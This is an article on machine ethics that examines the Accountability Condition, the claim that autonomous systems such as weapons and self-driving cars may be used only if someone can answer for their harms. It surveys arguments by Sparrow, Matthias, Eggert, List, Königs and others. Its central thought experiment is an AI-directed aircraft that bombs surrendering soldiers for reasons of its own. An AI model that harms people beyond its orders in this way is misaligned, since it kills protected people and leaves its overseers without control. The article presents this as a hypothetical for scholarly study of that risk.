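# The Accountability Condition: Must Someone Be Accountable Before Autonomous Systems May Be Used?

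## Autonomous systems that harm, and what it means to hold someone accountable

In the ethics of machines that harm people, an autonomous system is a machine that decides whether and whom to harm without further human input once someone has activated it. The main examples are autonomous weapons, which find and attack targets on their own, and self-driving cars, which decide when to brake or swerve and so, in some crashes, who gets hurt. Since the early 2000s, philosophers and lawyers have argued about who answers for the harm these machines do. Some hold that nobody may use the machines unless someone can answer for that harm, a claim called the Accountability Condition. Whether it is true depends partly on facts about war and traffic, but first on what it means to answer for a harm, because "responsible" can describe several different relations between a person and a bad outcome.

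In *Killer Robots*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2007) imagines an aircraft, directed by a sophisticated artificial intelligence, that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons, clearly signalled their surrender, and pose no threat. There was no targeting error or confusion in the orders, and the machine understood the situation and the likely results. Its reasons might be that guarding prisoners would be too burdensome, that the bombing would frighten other soldiers who saw it, or that it wanted revenge for destroyed robots. None of these would justify the killing, and a human pilot who did the same would immediately face a war crimes charge. Sparrow asks whom a court should try in this case: the robot, its programmers, the officer who sent it, or no one.

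The aircraft in the story understands the situation and kills anyway. Sparrow does not say how far any existing or future weapon could be autonomous in that way, but he takes the possibility seriously to see what would follow. A weapon needs much less than this to count as autonomous under the definitions governments use.

### What makes a harm autonomised

Harming is autonomised when an algorithm, rather than a person, decides whether to harm and whom. A drone pilot who picks out a truck on a video feed and fires a missile is killing by remote control, because the pilot still makes the decision. A landmine is a case of simple automation. Whoever laid it cannot know who will step on it, but the mine has only one response to one trigger and cannot distinguish a soldier from a farmer. An autonomous weapon selects whom to attack by comparing its sensor data with a description or learned pattern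 of a target. Autonomy in this sense means independence from human operators, which people chose to give the machine, and does not imply a conscience. It also varies by task, so the same aircraft may navigate by itself but leave the decision to fire to a person.

Official definitions are similar. The US Defense Department's directive, quoted in *Target Selection by AWS* (Sari, 2026), covers any weapon that can "select and engage targets" without further intervention once someone has activated it. The United Nations expert group on lethal autonomous weapons provisionally agreed on similar wording in its *Rolling Text* (2025), and added that a weapon can still count as one when a human operator has set the parameters of its targets. In September 2026, 128 countries agreed on a text that defines these weapons, a first step towards talks on a possible treaty (AFP, 2026).

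Definitions like the American one cover old machines as well as new ones. Sari's example is the Phalanx, a rapid-firing naval gun in service since 1980, which searches for fast objects approaching the ship, tracks them, fires and assesses the kill with no operator input during the engagement. Sparrow thinks "fire and forget" weapons, which steer themselves or pursue a target to some limited extent, raise no ethical questions beyond those raised by any modern long-range weapon. He is concerned with machines that form and revise their own equivalents of beliefs and desires and learn from experience, so that what they do is neither random nor predictable. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) takes a wider view than Sparrow. In *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), it describes autonomous weapons as already a reality and warns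 that their users will probably not know who or what they will strike, or when and where. This difference in scope matters because a conclusion about a machine with aims of its own may not apply to a gun like the Phalanx.

### Causing a harm and being to blame for it

Causal responsibility is the least demanding kind. Anyone whose conduct helped bring about an outcome has it, as the officer and the programmers in Sparrow's story plainly do. Moral responsibility is the relation to an outcome that makes praise or blame fair. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* separates the two with the example of a person who flips a switch and sets off an explosion that they had no reason to expect. They caused the explosion, but it is doubtful that they are to blame. The entry sets aside another everyday use, in which "a moral responsibility" means a duty, as when people say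 that one country has a moral responsibility to assist another.

Philosophers usually name control and knowledge as the two conditions for moral responsibility. *Legal and Moral Responsibility* (2009), a survey of responsibility in criminal law, illustrates control with the example of a visitor who knocks over and breaks a Ming vase while walking down a hall. If a running child hit him so hard that he stumbled into the vase, he had no control over whether it fell, and the owner has no grounds to blame him, even though his body broke it.

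*The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) illustrates the knowledge condition with the example of John, who presses a button on a wall, believing it is a light switch. The button starts a treadmill that Mary is standing on, and she falls and breaks an arm. John controlled his finger but did not know what he was doing, which at first sight excuses him. Ignorance does not always excuse, though. If John works at the fitness centre and threw away the operating booklet unread, or never looked at the warning sign above the button, most philosophers allow that he may be to blame for not knowing, and therefore for the broken arm.

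Philosophers disagree about how much John must foresee. Some require him to believe that an event of just this kind might follow from his act, while others require only a belief that someone might get hurt. Many accounts require only that the agent could reasonably have foreseen the harm. An officer who launches an autonomous weapon may foresee harm only in general terms, knowing that the weapon will sometimes attack the wrong people but not which people or when.

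Legal responsibility corresponds only roughly to moral responsibility. Someone who breaks a vase through carelessness is morally responsible, but the English offence of criminal damage, as *Legal and Moral Responsibility* explains, requires that he intended the damage or realised he might cause it. In other cases, the law holds people responsible when morality does not. Under strict liability, a person who causes polluting matter to enter protected waters commits an offence even if he could not reasonably have known he was doing so. Sparrow's question about the bombed soldiers concerns both moral and legal responsibility; he says that causal responsibility is not enough.

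### Answering, being punished, paying

To hold someone accountable is to treat them as fairly open to blame, to sanction, or to demands for explanation and repair. Someone can owe an explanation without deserving blame. Suppose you find your parked car badly damaged and a neighbour says that he drove into it. You could not fairly blame him straight away, but you would expect an explanation, and you could criticise him if he shrugged and walked off. *Legal and Moral Responsibility* calls this first stage answerability. The neighbour may have a justification, such as that he rightly swerved to avoid a small boy who ran into the road. Or he may have an excuse, such as that the steering failed even though he had looked after the car conscientiously. Either reply admits that he damaged the car but averts blame. If he has no such reply, or a poor one, such as that he swerved to avoid a snail, he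 moves to the second stage, liability, and blame is appropriate. If he had been unconscious at the wheel after an unforeseeable fit, he would be denying responsibility altogether, because the collision would not be something he did.

Of the two, answerability is much easier to establish. In ordinary morality, people must answer even for blameless accidents, but a criminal court normally requires the prosecution to prove both the act and a guilty state of mind before the defendant must answer for anything.

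Two forms of liability matter here. Someone is liable to punishment if it would be fair to penalise them, which on the usual view requires that they be to blame. Liability to compensate is a duty to make good a loss, and it can exist even when no one did anything wrong. The neighbour who saved the boy acted rightly, but your car is still wrecked, and it seems he should at least offer to help with the repair.

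Judith Jarvis Thomson's *Some Ruminations on Rights* (1977) builds an account of rights on this kind of thought. A child will die without a certain drug. The only supply within reach is yours, in a locked box on your back porch, and you are out of town and can't be asked. Thomson thinks the rescuers may break the box and give the child the drug. In her terms, they *infringe* your rights, because you had a right that this not happen without your consent. They do not *violate* your rights, because violating a right means infringing it wrongly, and they did nothing wrong. The rescuers must afterwards offer to pay at least some of the cost of the box and the drug, and she argues that they would not owe you this if you had no right against the break-in.

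Someone who thinks all rights are absolute has to describe the case differently. They could say that the rescuers acted wrongly but excusably. Thomson replies that the rescuers may have acted calmly after weighing everything relevant, so it is unclear what would excuse them. The other option is to narrow the right, so that you only ever had a right against break-ins when no child's life is at stake. The duty to pay counts against this second option. Philosophers still disagree about whether rights can be permissibly infringed. Thomson herself limits when they can be. If the only way to save the child were to kill you, the rescuers could not permissibly do so, because your right not to be killed is far more stringent than your right to a box.

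An act is permissible when it is not wrong, all things considered. The considerations behind that verdict are often pro tanto reasons, which have weight but can be outweighed by other reasons. Your ownership of the drug is a pro tanto reason against taking it, but the child's life outweighs it. If the absence of accountability is only a pro tanto reason against using a machine, then saving enough lives could outweigh it, but not if that absence makes the use impermissible outright.

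### The responsibility gap

Machines have always hurt people, and there is a settled way to decide who is responsible. Andreas Matthias describes it in *The responsibility gap* (2004). The manufacturer specifies what a device will do, in effect through the operating manual, and so hands control to the operator, who accepts responsibility by using the device as specified. Someone who burns down his house with an ordinary candle is solely responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because candles are not supposed to explode.

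Matthias then describes two vehicles on Mars. A technician on Earth steers the first by remote control through a sandstorm, with a signal delay of twenty minutes, and it falls into a hole. Nobody is at fault, and society bears the loss as it does with other accidents. The second vehicle steers itself and learns from experience. It stores an image of each stretch of ground it crosses, with an estimate of how hard the crossing was, and uses these records to choose its route. It also falls into a hole. The operator gave no command that led there. The programmer can say that the method was sound, the code was correct, and the vehicle chose its route based on experience it gathered after landing. Matthias also gives the examples of a lift that adapts to traffic in an office tower and strands an executive for half an hour, and a robot pet that teaches itself to gallop and injures a child. Machines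 that learn by trial and error while in use must make mistakes in order to improve, so error is part of their design and not merely a defect in the product.

Matthias concludes that, for a growing class of machine actions, "nobody has enough control over the machine's actions" to take on responsibility for them. He calls this the responsibility gap. In the case of autonomous systems, a responsibility gap is a harm for which no one is morally responsible because the system that caused it acted autonomously. Whether any such harms exist is contested.

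The first Mars vehicle shows that a gap requires more than the lack of a culprit. Da Silva (2024), in the literature survey *Responsibility Gaps*, makes the same point with the example of a storm that destroys someone's home. The owner may long for someone to blame, but if everyone took reasonable precautions, nobody thinks that someone ought to be to blame. Da Silva defines a gap as a mismatch between the responsibility we can assign under leading theories and the larger amount that seems due according to robust intuitions. On this definition a gap can be partial, with people responsible for some of the harm but not all of it. The survey also reports a stricter test from the philosopher Himmelreich, which has three requirements: something acts, if only minimally; no one is responsible for what it did; and a human who did the same would have been responsible. Sparrow's story is designed to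 meet the third requirement, since a human pilot would stand trial. He set out to ask whether it meets the second.

In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci argue that the term "responsibility gap" covers four separate problems, and that Matthias described only one of them.

- In a culpability gap, AI makes events so hard to predict and control that everyone involved has a legitimate excuse, as after a road crash that no individual could have foreseen or prevented.
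- A moral accountability gap opens when people can no longer explain their own decisions to one another, like a doctor who cannot tell a patient the grounds for a diagnosis that came from an opaque system.
- A public accountability gap is a similar loss between officials and citizens, for instance when a welfare agency relies on software that its private contractors cannot or will not explain.
- An active responsibility gap concerns duties to prevent harm, which the people who design or use AI may not recognise or may be unable or unmotivated to meet, such as soldiers who know the law of war but have too little training on a new weapon to keep to it.

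Da Silva objects to the longer list because the four gaps have different causes and may need different remedies, so a common name invites confusion. Da Silva reserves the term for the mismatch in backward-looking responsibility. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) goes further, calling the current concept defective and dividing it into "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments". The case of the surrendering soldiers illustrates Da Silva's objection. Engineers might one day recover a complete record of why the aircraft dropped its bombs, which would give the families an explanation, but there might still be no one to put on trial.

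## What the Accountability Condition says

Even if nobody could stand trial for bombing the surrendering soldiers, we would need another premise to conclude that sending the aircraft was wrong. In *Autonomised harming*, the philosopher Linda Eggert (2023) calls this premise the Accountability Condition. It makes the possibility of holding someone accountable "a condition for the permissibility of autonomised harming". That is, people may let a machine decide whether and whom to harm only if someone can be held accountable for the harm it does. Eggert presents the condition as an assumption she finds in other people's work and asks what could support it.

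### Whether the rival camps share it

Eggert sorts the mainstream views into three camps. One, to which Sparrow belongs, holds that autonomised harming inevitably opens a responsibility gap.

Others trace the harm back to people. On one version of this view, which Eggert calls the Fault View, an officer who activates a weapon knowing that it may attack the wrong people may be reckless, and one who is unaware of the risk may be negligent. Wood (2024) takes a view of this kind about military technology, holding that in almost all cases some human is "ultimately and obviously responsible" for the decision to deploy and for everything that follows from it.

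The remaining camp likens AI systems to social institutions, which also act through the contributions of many people. Christian List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, uses the example of the Herald of Free Enterprise, a passenger ferry that sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the ferry company, but the legal proceedings never assigned individuals responsibility that seemed to match the disaster. List would hold the company itself responsible, and he thinks some AI systems could one day be responsible in the same way.

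According to Eggert, all three camps assume that whether we may use autonomous systems depends partly on whether accountability is possible. Some writers say so outright. In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens agree with Sparrow that someone must be responsible for every action in a military conflict, and argue that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept that responsibility.

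The assumption is harder to find in other writers. Someone who blames an officer for what a weapon did could consistently add that the weapon would have been permissible even with nobody to blame. So could Kiener, who argues in *AI and Responsibility* that AI produces an abundance of responsibility, not a gap. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, trace robots' killings to commanders and politicians, but they deny that every permissible killing must leave someone to blame. In their survey of the debate, *Responsibility Before Freedom*, Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke (2023) also describe a group they call "trivialisers", who doubt that the gap is a genuine worry and have no place in Eggert's scheme. The condition is common in this literature, though not everyone accepts it, and it would explain why so many people work so hard to close gaps.

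### Prohibition and permission from one premise

Opponents and defenders of autonomous systems can both start from the condition. The argument for prohibition runs:

- P1: Autonomised harming is permissible only if someone can be held accountable for it.
- P2: When a sufficiently autonomous system does harm, no one can be held accountable for it.
- Conclusion: Harming by means of such a system is impermissible.

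The argument for permission keeps P1 and reverses P2:

- P1: Autonomised harming is permissible only if someone can be held accountable for it.
- P2*: When this system does harm, someone can be held accountable for it.
- Conclusion: Harming by means of this system is permissible.

The argument for prohibition is valid, but the argument for permission is invalid as it stands, because P1 gives only a necessary condition. A passenger needs a ticket to board an international flight, but a ticket is not enough without a passport. To make the argument valid, its defender must add the premise that the system meets every other moral requirement. In their own case for killer robots, Simpson and Müller defend two necessary conditions for using the robots justly, but say that a robot that met both might still be impermissible, for instance because owning such weapons makes it too easy to go to war.

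In *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI*, Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby (2023) argue that using opaque AI systems in medicine can be permissible even though they create responsibility gaps. In their example, a radiologist suspects that a patient's tumour is malignant, but an AI system with a better record than his classifies it as benign with high confidence. He defers to the system and orders no biopsy, and the patient dies of the cancer. Lang and colleagues argue that clinicians, hospitals and developers should voluntarily take on some responsibility for errors for which they are not strictly to blame, and that using the systems is permissible if they do. This conclusion assumes that nothing else is wrong with the systems. The example is also a borderline case of autonomised harming, because the radiologist made the final decision himself.

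The condition is therefore more useful to a system's opponents than to its defenders. Opponents can prove the system impermissible by showing that nobody could be accountable for its harms, whereas defenders who find someone accountable have removed only one objection.

### A version for war and a version for regulators

Sparrow stated a version of the condition for war sixteen years before Eggert named it. In his view, an army fights justly only if someone can be held responsible for each enemy it kills, and in particular for any civilians. He bases this on respect for the enemy and on what is needed for the rules of war to apply at all. The requirement covers legitimate killings of enemy soldiers, so the person responsible for a death need not have done anything wrong. It is enough that someone accepts responsibility for the decision to kill or could be held responsible for it. The requirement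 also applies to every means of fighting, autonomous or not.

List's version applies beyond war. Lang and colleagues summarise it as the view that we should tolerate new forms of AI only if we can fill any responsibility gaps they create. His own wording is narrower, because it covers only autonomous systems in "high-stakes settings". Society would have to decide which settings count, but his examples come from transport, medicine, finance and the military. His version is also more demanding than the summary suggests, because it would have regulators license a system only if structures are already in place to ensure that the system or at least its legal representatives are fit to be held responsible. Being able to fill the gap after an accident would not be enough.

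In List's account, an agent needs knowledge, control, and the ability to make judgements about right and wrong and respond to them if it is to be fit to be held responsible. He thought in 2021 that existing AI systems fell short of this. Where it is unrealistic to build a system that qualifies, he would consider strict liability for the owners or operators. He makes a parallel proposal for powerful companies, which he thinks should be allowed to operate only if their procedures make them fit to answer for what they do.

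Sparrow tells people who fight wars what it would be wrong for them to do, while List tells regulators what to allow. Someone could think List's licensing rule is sensible policy, because it stops firms from avoiding responsibility by blaming their algorithms, without thinking that every use of an unlicensed system is wrong in itself.

Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke derive a general version of the condition from a theory of rights. They argue that something may act freely in a society only if it can recognise the same freedom in others and is open to blame or punishment when it undermines their rights. Autonomous machines fail this test, so a machine may act only on a right that its user lends it, and the user answers for what it does. On this view, someone is responsible before the machine does anything, and a responsibility gap appears only if people forget that the machine had no right of its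 own to act.

### What a precise version must settle

These versions leave several questions open, the first being what kind of accountability they require. Eggert points out that someone can owe compensation merely because they caused the harm or benefited from an injustice, which is not enough to make them liable to punishment.

In an example from Simpson and Müller, an anti-malarial drug ought to cause hallucinations in no more than one patient in 1,000. The drug stays within this limit, but a patient called Andy hallucinates. The company knowingly sells a product that can cause serious harm, so it is responsible for what happened to Andy and may owe him compensation. But it has met the moral standard, so nobody is to blame. A condition that required only that someone compensate Andy would therefore allow the company to sell the drug, while one that required someone to blame would forbid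 it, along with a great many other medicines.

The phrase "can be held accountable" is just as loose. In its weakest sense, it requires only an arrangement that would make a person answer in principle, such as a liability law that no parliament has passed. In a practical sense, it requires courts with jurisdiction, adequate records and a defendant within reach. Neither sense requires the accountability to be fair. A military court could convict the officer who launched the aircraft in Sparrow's example, which would satisfy a purely practical condition, but Sparrow thinks the officer would be punished for decisions that no human controlled. He therefore concludes that using such weapons is unfair either to the people they may kill or to the officer.

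Sparrow's version requires someone who can *justly* be held responsible, even if no one succeeds in holding them responsible. He observes that we often cannot punish the person who committed a crime, and that guilt requires only that punishment would be appropriate. For example, a war criminal who dies in hiding was still the right person to try.

List wants arrangements that work in practice, and he has been criticised for neglecting fairness. Da Silva (2022), in *Autonomous artificial intelligence and liability*, objects that strict liability would make people fully legally responsible for harms when, by hypothesis, they are not fully morally responsible for them, just so that society has someone to hold responsible.

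It also matters whether the condition applies to every harm. Sparrow says that someone must be answerable for each death in war, but he regards accidents as regrettable failures to live up to this principle. In his view, accidents do not by themselves make a weapon unethical. A weapon is unethical when its nature makes it "typically impossible to identify or hold individuals responsible" for the casualties it causes.

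A requirement that someone be accountable for every harm from every technology would be very hard to accept. Simpson and Müller imagine a bridge, built to a sound standard, that collapses in rainfall expected only once in 300 years. People die, but no one is at fault, because the money for a stronger bridge was better spent elsewhere. Anyone who would require accountability for every harm from autonomous systems alone has to explain how those systems differ from bridges. The obvious difference is that a bridge does not select its victims, but a further argument must show why selecting victims calls for someone to blame.

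"Typically" also leaves unclear which deaths to count. Simpson and Müller mention a hypothetical robot that attacks one non-combatant for every 100 combatants. Suppose the commander can answer for the deaths of the combatants, having sent the robot to attack them, but nobody can answer for the deaths of the non-combatants. Someone can then be held responsible nearly always if all the deaths are counted, but never if only non-combatant deaths are. Sparrow's special mention of civilian deaths suggests that he would count them separately. His version needs this, because otherwise a weapon could meet the condition by killing enough combatants.

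### From a condition to a consideration

The remaining choice is whether accountability is a strict requirement or a pro tanto reason. Eggert's wording shifts on this point. Her definition makes the possibility of accountability a condition of permissibility. In discussing what might justify the condition, she supposes that this possibility is "a self-standing consideration relevant to determining the permissibility" of autonomous systems. Later she writes as if the condition only made the chance to put wrongs right an independent consideration, whose weight may vary by case.

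Unlike a consideration, a condition cannot be outweighed. A valid licence is a condition of driving legally, and skill doesn't make up for not having one. Good visibility is a consideration in deciding whether to set out, and an urgent enough errand can justify driving in fog.

Eggert then asks whether we should prefer a world with more harm, for which people can be held accountable, to a world with less harm and no accountability. She calls this choice the Reduction/Rectification Conflict. A strict condition would already rule out using the machines, so by treating the question as open, she treats accountability as something to weigh. Her Rectificatory Imperative, the claim that the ability to put wrongs right is worth protecting, also fits this weaker reading, because it shows at most that a world with this ability is better if all else is equal.

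Replacing P1 with a pro tanto reason weakens the argument for prohibition. The argument then shows only that there is a reason against using the system, and an opponent must also show that nothing outweighs that reason. The change also makes the claim about the rival camps easier to believe, since people can agree that accountability matters without agreeing that nothing is permissible in its absence. Eggert describes the first camp as holding that the use of autonomous systems is pro tanto impermissible. Sparrow himself makes the stronger claim that if no one can justly be held responsible for what these weapons do, it is unethical to use them in war.

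These choices determine how demanding the condition is. The most demanding version forbids any system that decides whom to harm, whatever its benefits, unless someone could fairly be blamed for each harm it does. Under the mildest version, a system is somewhat harder to justify if its victims usually have no one to compensate them. Under an intermediate version, ordinary gains in safety do not override the requirement, but preventing a catastrophe does.

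### A landmine, a runaway trolley and a compensation fund

Suppose a landmine kills a farmer. Eggert's condition does not strictly apply, because a mine makes no decisions and the harm is merely automated. Sparrow's version does apply, and he thinks mines breach it. He argues that when soldiers use anti-personnel mines or other indiscriminate weapons, no one takes responsibility for the decision about who gets killed. Yet he concedes in a note on weapons of mass destruction that we readily hold whoever used or ordered them responsible for all the deaths, since that person should have expected civilians to die and no one else is a plausible candidate. The same reasoning applies to whoever laid the mine. If the condition requires only that someone be to blame for the farmer's death, the mine satisfies it, and the objection to mines must be something else, most obviously that they cannot distinguish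 farmers from soldiers. Mines breach the condition only if it also requires someone to answer for the choice of this particular victim. That requirement is much stronger, and an artillery shell that lands off target might not meet it either.

Eggert describes a case in which wind sets a trolley moving and it runs over an innocent person. No one is accountable, but no one has acted impermissibly either, because no one used the trolley to do anything. The victim was unlucky. Eggert thinks being hit by an autonomous vehicle is unlike both this and being hit by a reckless driver. The Accountability Condition therefore applies only where somebody chose to use a machine. But somebody can then always be asked to answer for that choice, and if this were enough, the condition would hardly ever rule anything out. To exclude any system, it must require that someone be accountable for the harm itself,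 not just for the decision to deploy. Wood and others who trace harm to humans reply that responsibility for deployment carries responsibility for what follows, and much of the dispute over gaps is about whether it does.

In the third case, a medical AI system injures a patient, and a fund pays for the injury while no one is blamed. Da Silva proposes a no-fault insurance scheme like this, which would compensate everyone harmed by medical AI and hold no one liable for harms for which they are not morally responsible. A condition that requires someone to blame rules this out. A condition that requires compensation seems to allow it if the point is that victims get paid, but not if a particular person or firm must owe the payment because of what happened. The scheme also fails List's test as he words it, because neither the system nor a representative has to be fit to answer for the injury.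 Da Silva takes this as evidence against the test, because it is hard to see why regulators should forbid the system if patients are better off with it and the injured are compensated. He allows that such schemes may not be available in every setting, and one for people killed by a weapon would be harder to defend.

### Other objections to autonomous systems

The Accountability Condition differs from the demand for human control over autonomous systems, though people often conflate the two. Eggert reports that the standard position on autonomous weapons is that humans must keep control because no one can hold the weapons accountable, which makes control a means to accountability. But a human can make the final decision and still be hard to hold accountable. Sparrow describes a fighter pilot whose display shows objects as moving icons, which an AI system has labelled as friend or foe and ranked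 by threat. The pilot decides to fire, but if the labels were wrong, it is unclear how much of the blame is the pilot's. Conversely, under strict liability, an owner with no control over a machine can be made to pay for what it does.

Explainability concerns what investigators can find out. List recommends a proposal to fit AI systems with an "ethical black box", like an aircraft's flight recorder, that logs sensor readings and the system's internal states so that investigators can reconstruct its decisions after an accident. This would help them decide whether a harm was justified. Eggert imagines an autonomous weapon that destroys an arms factory and kills civilians nearby. The weapon may have treated their deaths as a proportionate side effect of a legitimate attack, or it may have malfunctioned and hit the factory by chance. No one can assess the killings without knowing which happened.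 Explainability is close to being part of accountability if accountability means only that someone can be made to explain. It is not enough if accountability means blame, because a perfect explanation may show that everyone involved took proper care.

A reliable machine seldom harms the wrong people, but its reliability does not determine who is accountable when it does. Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke compare it with an employee who makes far fewer mistakes than average. If that employee wrongs someone, a good record does not make the wrong an accident. Reliability does affect how often the question of accountability comes up and, on the pro tanto reading, how much good there is to weigh against having no one accountable.

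Another objection is that machines cannot exercise moral judgement. Eggert thinks that decisions about harming people require the ability to recognise and weigh what matters morally in a situation, and a desire to decide correctly. If a machine lacks these, that may itself be a reason not to leave such decisions to it, just as we would not appoint psychopaths as criminal court judges. This objection could hold even if the Accountability Condition were met. If a minister promised to answer personally for every bad verdict, someone would be accountable, but a psychopath would still be the wrong person to appoint. For List, by contrast, moral judgement is one of the ways to meet the condition. A self-driving car that could really reason about whether to hit a child or swerve into a parked vehicle, and had the necessary information and control, could qualify for a licence without a human taking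 over its responsibility.

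## The argument from respect and the rules of war

Sparrow's two main arguments for requiring accountability in war concern what we owe an enemy and what must be true for the rules of war to apply. Neither depends on whether accountability saves lives, although Sparrow adds that losing the ability to prosecute war crimes would also have disastrous effects. Both arguments belong to *jus in bello*, the moral rules on how to fight a war, not whether to start one.

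### What we owe the people we kill

The argument from respect runs:

- R1: If morality governs war at all, we owe our enemies a minimum of respect even while we are killing them.
- R2: We show them this respect only if someone accepts responsibility for the decision to take their lives, or we could fairly hold someone responsible for it.
- R3: When a sufficiently autonomous weapon kills, no one accepts responsibility for that decision, and we could not fairly hold anyone responsible for it.
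- Conclusion: Killing people with such a weapon denies them the respect we owe them.

R3 asserts a responsibility gap, so its truth depends on whether the programmer, the commander or the machine can be held responsible. Anyone who thinks it wrong to shoot prisoners will find R1 hard to reject. R2 is the argument's main moral claim, and Sparrow supports it with a comparison. If no one answers for an enemy's death, he writes, we treat the enemy "like vermin", as though we could exterminate them without moral regard. A person's death calls for a justification that could be offered to that person, or to someone on their behalf, while a farmer who poisons the rats in his barn needs no such justification. Sparrow adds that relatives of the dead are entitled to an explanation of the death, including who is responsible and what that person's reasons were.

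In Sparrow's story of the aircraft, the machine has reasons for bombing the soldiers who surrendered. He adds in a note that these may be only a calculation that weighs battlefield factors, which an observer describes as if it were a motive. An engineer could read the calculation out to the soldiers' families, but no one could defend it to them as their own reason. The officer could defend her reasons for launching the aircraft, but those were not reasons for bombing men who had surrendered. The families do lose something by not getting an answer from someone who had a reason for the killing, but families in ordinary wars often go without one too. The parents of a soldier killed by shellfire rarely learn who fired or why. Sparrow can reply that an answer exists in the parents' case, even if they never hear it.

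It is less clear that respect depends on anything that happens after the killing. In his notes, Sparrow traces his idea of respect to the philosopher Thomas Nagel's article *War and Massacre* (1972). In *Robots and respect*, Sparrow (2016) quotes at length the article's central principle, that whatever we do to another person intentionally "must be aimed at him as a subject". This principle concerns the attitude of the person acting at the time of the act.

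Suppose an officer confirms that a building is a barracks, that no civilians are near it, and that destroying it will shorten the battle. She orders the strike, and enemy shells then kill her and burn every record. No one can now hold her to account, yet she did not treat the dead soldiers as vermin. Sparrow could agree, because he requires only that there be someone it *would* be fair to hold responsible. Now suppose another officer destroys a barracks without checking who is inside, then confesses and serves his sentence. He has been fully accountable, but he showed no respect for the people he attacked, because he differed from the first officer in how he decided to strike.

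Accountability may still matter in its own right. A judge might reach correct verdicts by careful reasoning, but sit in secret, give no reasons and allow no appeal. Even the guilty people she convicted would have a complaint, because she had left them no way to challenge her. The same complaint would apply to an army that arranged its killing so that no one ever had to justify a death. This is probably the best argument for R2.

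The judge does owe a justification, however, and people can owe a justification without being to blame. Anyone may ask an officer who launches an autonomous weapon why she launched it there, against those people, knowing how often it errs. If her reasons are good, she can give them to the family of everyone it kills, including those it kills by mistake. Respect therefore supports requiring someone to answer for the decision to expose people to the weapon. To rule such weapons out, Sparrow needs the stronger claim that we owe each victim a person who decided on *that* death. He comes close to this claim when he objects to mines on the grounds that it is "mere accident that these particular civilian deaths occurred". But a bomber crew who expect to kill about five of the civilians living near an arms factory also leave to chance which five die. Most people who accept the rules of war think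 the crew may go ahead if the target is important enough.

Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, objects to R2 on different grounds. He reads Sparrow as adding a new rule to *jus in bello*, that someone must be responsible for the deaths in a war, and he finds the case for it weak. He treats respect as a message, and he thinks saving the life of a single soldier or civilian would obviously matter more than sending that message by giving up autonomous weapons. A government could also send it by putting up monuments to the people its autonomous weapons kill, or commanders could observe an occasional minute's silence. Königs thinks the most powerful way to express respect for civilians is to do everything possible to avoid killing them, which might require using autonomous weapons.

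Sparrow's wording suggests this reading, since he calls the acceptance of responsibility a "minimal expression of respect". But he also calls it the least we *owe* our enemies, and we cannot usually meet an obligation by offering something else. An employer who withholds wages still owes them after naming a building after the staff. Similarly, if we owe the dead someone who must answer for killing them, a monument is no substitute. Königs's point about saving a life still holds, because even a real obligation may be overridden when a life is at stake, just as the child's need for the drug overrides the owner's right to the locked box in Thomson's example. Respect would then supply only a pro tanto reason against the weapons. Königs is willing to grant no more than that, and he thinks the reason is weak.

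### Rules that need someone to follow them

Sparrow says that we may think of his requirement either as one of the rules of *jus in bello* or as a precondition of applying those rules at all. The second idea gives a separate argument:

- A1: The rules of war govern what people do to one another in war.
- A2: Such a rule applies to an attack only if we can identify the persons responsible for the attack.
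- A3: When a sufficiently autonomous weapon attacks, no one is responsible for the attack.
- Conclusion: The rules of war do not apply to its attacks.

His example is the rule of discrimination, which requires combatants to distinguish legitimate targets from illegitimate ones. He thinks this rule assumes we can say who is responsible for an attack that may break it.

The political philosopher Michael Walzer had expressed a similar thought thirty years earlier in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), where he wrote that there can be no justice in war unless there are "ultimately, responsible men and women". Königs sees an echo of this line in Sparrow and remarks that Walzer offers little support for it. Sparrow does not quote the line, and he cites Walzer's book only for other pages, in a note on indiscriminate weapons. The line would not fully support his argument anyway. "Ultimately" suggests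 that someone, perhaps a general or a minister, must answer for the conduct of a war, and that could be true even if no one were to blame for many of the deaths. Walzer also denies that conscripts are to blame merely for taking part in an unjust war.

The argument depends on whether "responsible" means having a duty or being to blame. If a tiger gets into a prison camp and kills a captive, the tiger breaks no rule of war, because rules do not bind tigers. If the guards let it in, they have broken one. To apply the rule, we have to find someone who had a duty to protect the captive, but not someone to blame. If the enemy disguises a hospital as a barracks and an officer shells it after making every check she could, she may have a complete excuse, but the rule of discrimination bound her throughout.

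A2 is therefore plausible if "responsible" means "bound by the rule" and implausible if it means "to blame for the deaths". A3, which Sparrow defends as a claim about blame, is implausible as a claim about duties. It would then mean that no one has any duty concerning what an autonomous weapon attacks, but the officer who decides to launch it plainly does. Both premises are plausible only if "responsible" changes its meaning between them, and then the conclusion does not follow.

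Königs objects to the same argument by going through the rules themselves. He lists three:

- Combatants must intentionally attack only military objectives.
- Harm that they foresee but do not intend must be proportionate to the military advantage.
- They must use the least harmful means feasible.

If people program and deploy an autonomous weapon in a way that meets these conditions, the war is just in this respect, even if no one is responsible for what the weapon does. If they fail to meet the conditions, as can happen when civilians are killed, the war is unjust, and finding someone to hold responsible would not change that.

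This argument skips a step, because "intentionally", "foresee" and "feasible" all refer to somebody's mind or options. In Sparrow's story, no human being intended to attack the surrendering soldiers. If machines cannot intend anything either, no one intentionally attacked an illegitimate target, and the first rule, as Königs words it, was not broken even though the soldiers were killed. To find a violation, he has to look at how people programmed and deployed the aircraft.

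*Factors shaping the legal implications of increasingly autonomous military systems* (2016), a law article, argues that programming a system to make legally regulated decisions shifts control of and responsibility for those decisions from the traditional decision-makers to the people who develop and deploy the system. The article also suggests that there may be limits to how well the law of war can regulate the new relationship between soldiers and their weapons. The people who develop and deploy these systems are bound by the rules, but they may not know enough to follow them. Proportionality, for example, requires someone to compare the civilian deaths an attack will probably cause with the advantage it will bring. An engineer who wrote the software years earlier cannot know the advantage. The officer knows what the battle is for, but may not know what the weapon will strike. Both could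 do their jobs properly without anyone making the comparison.

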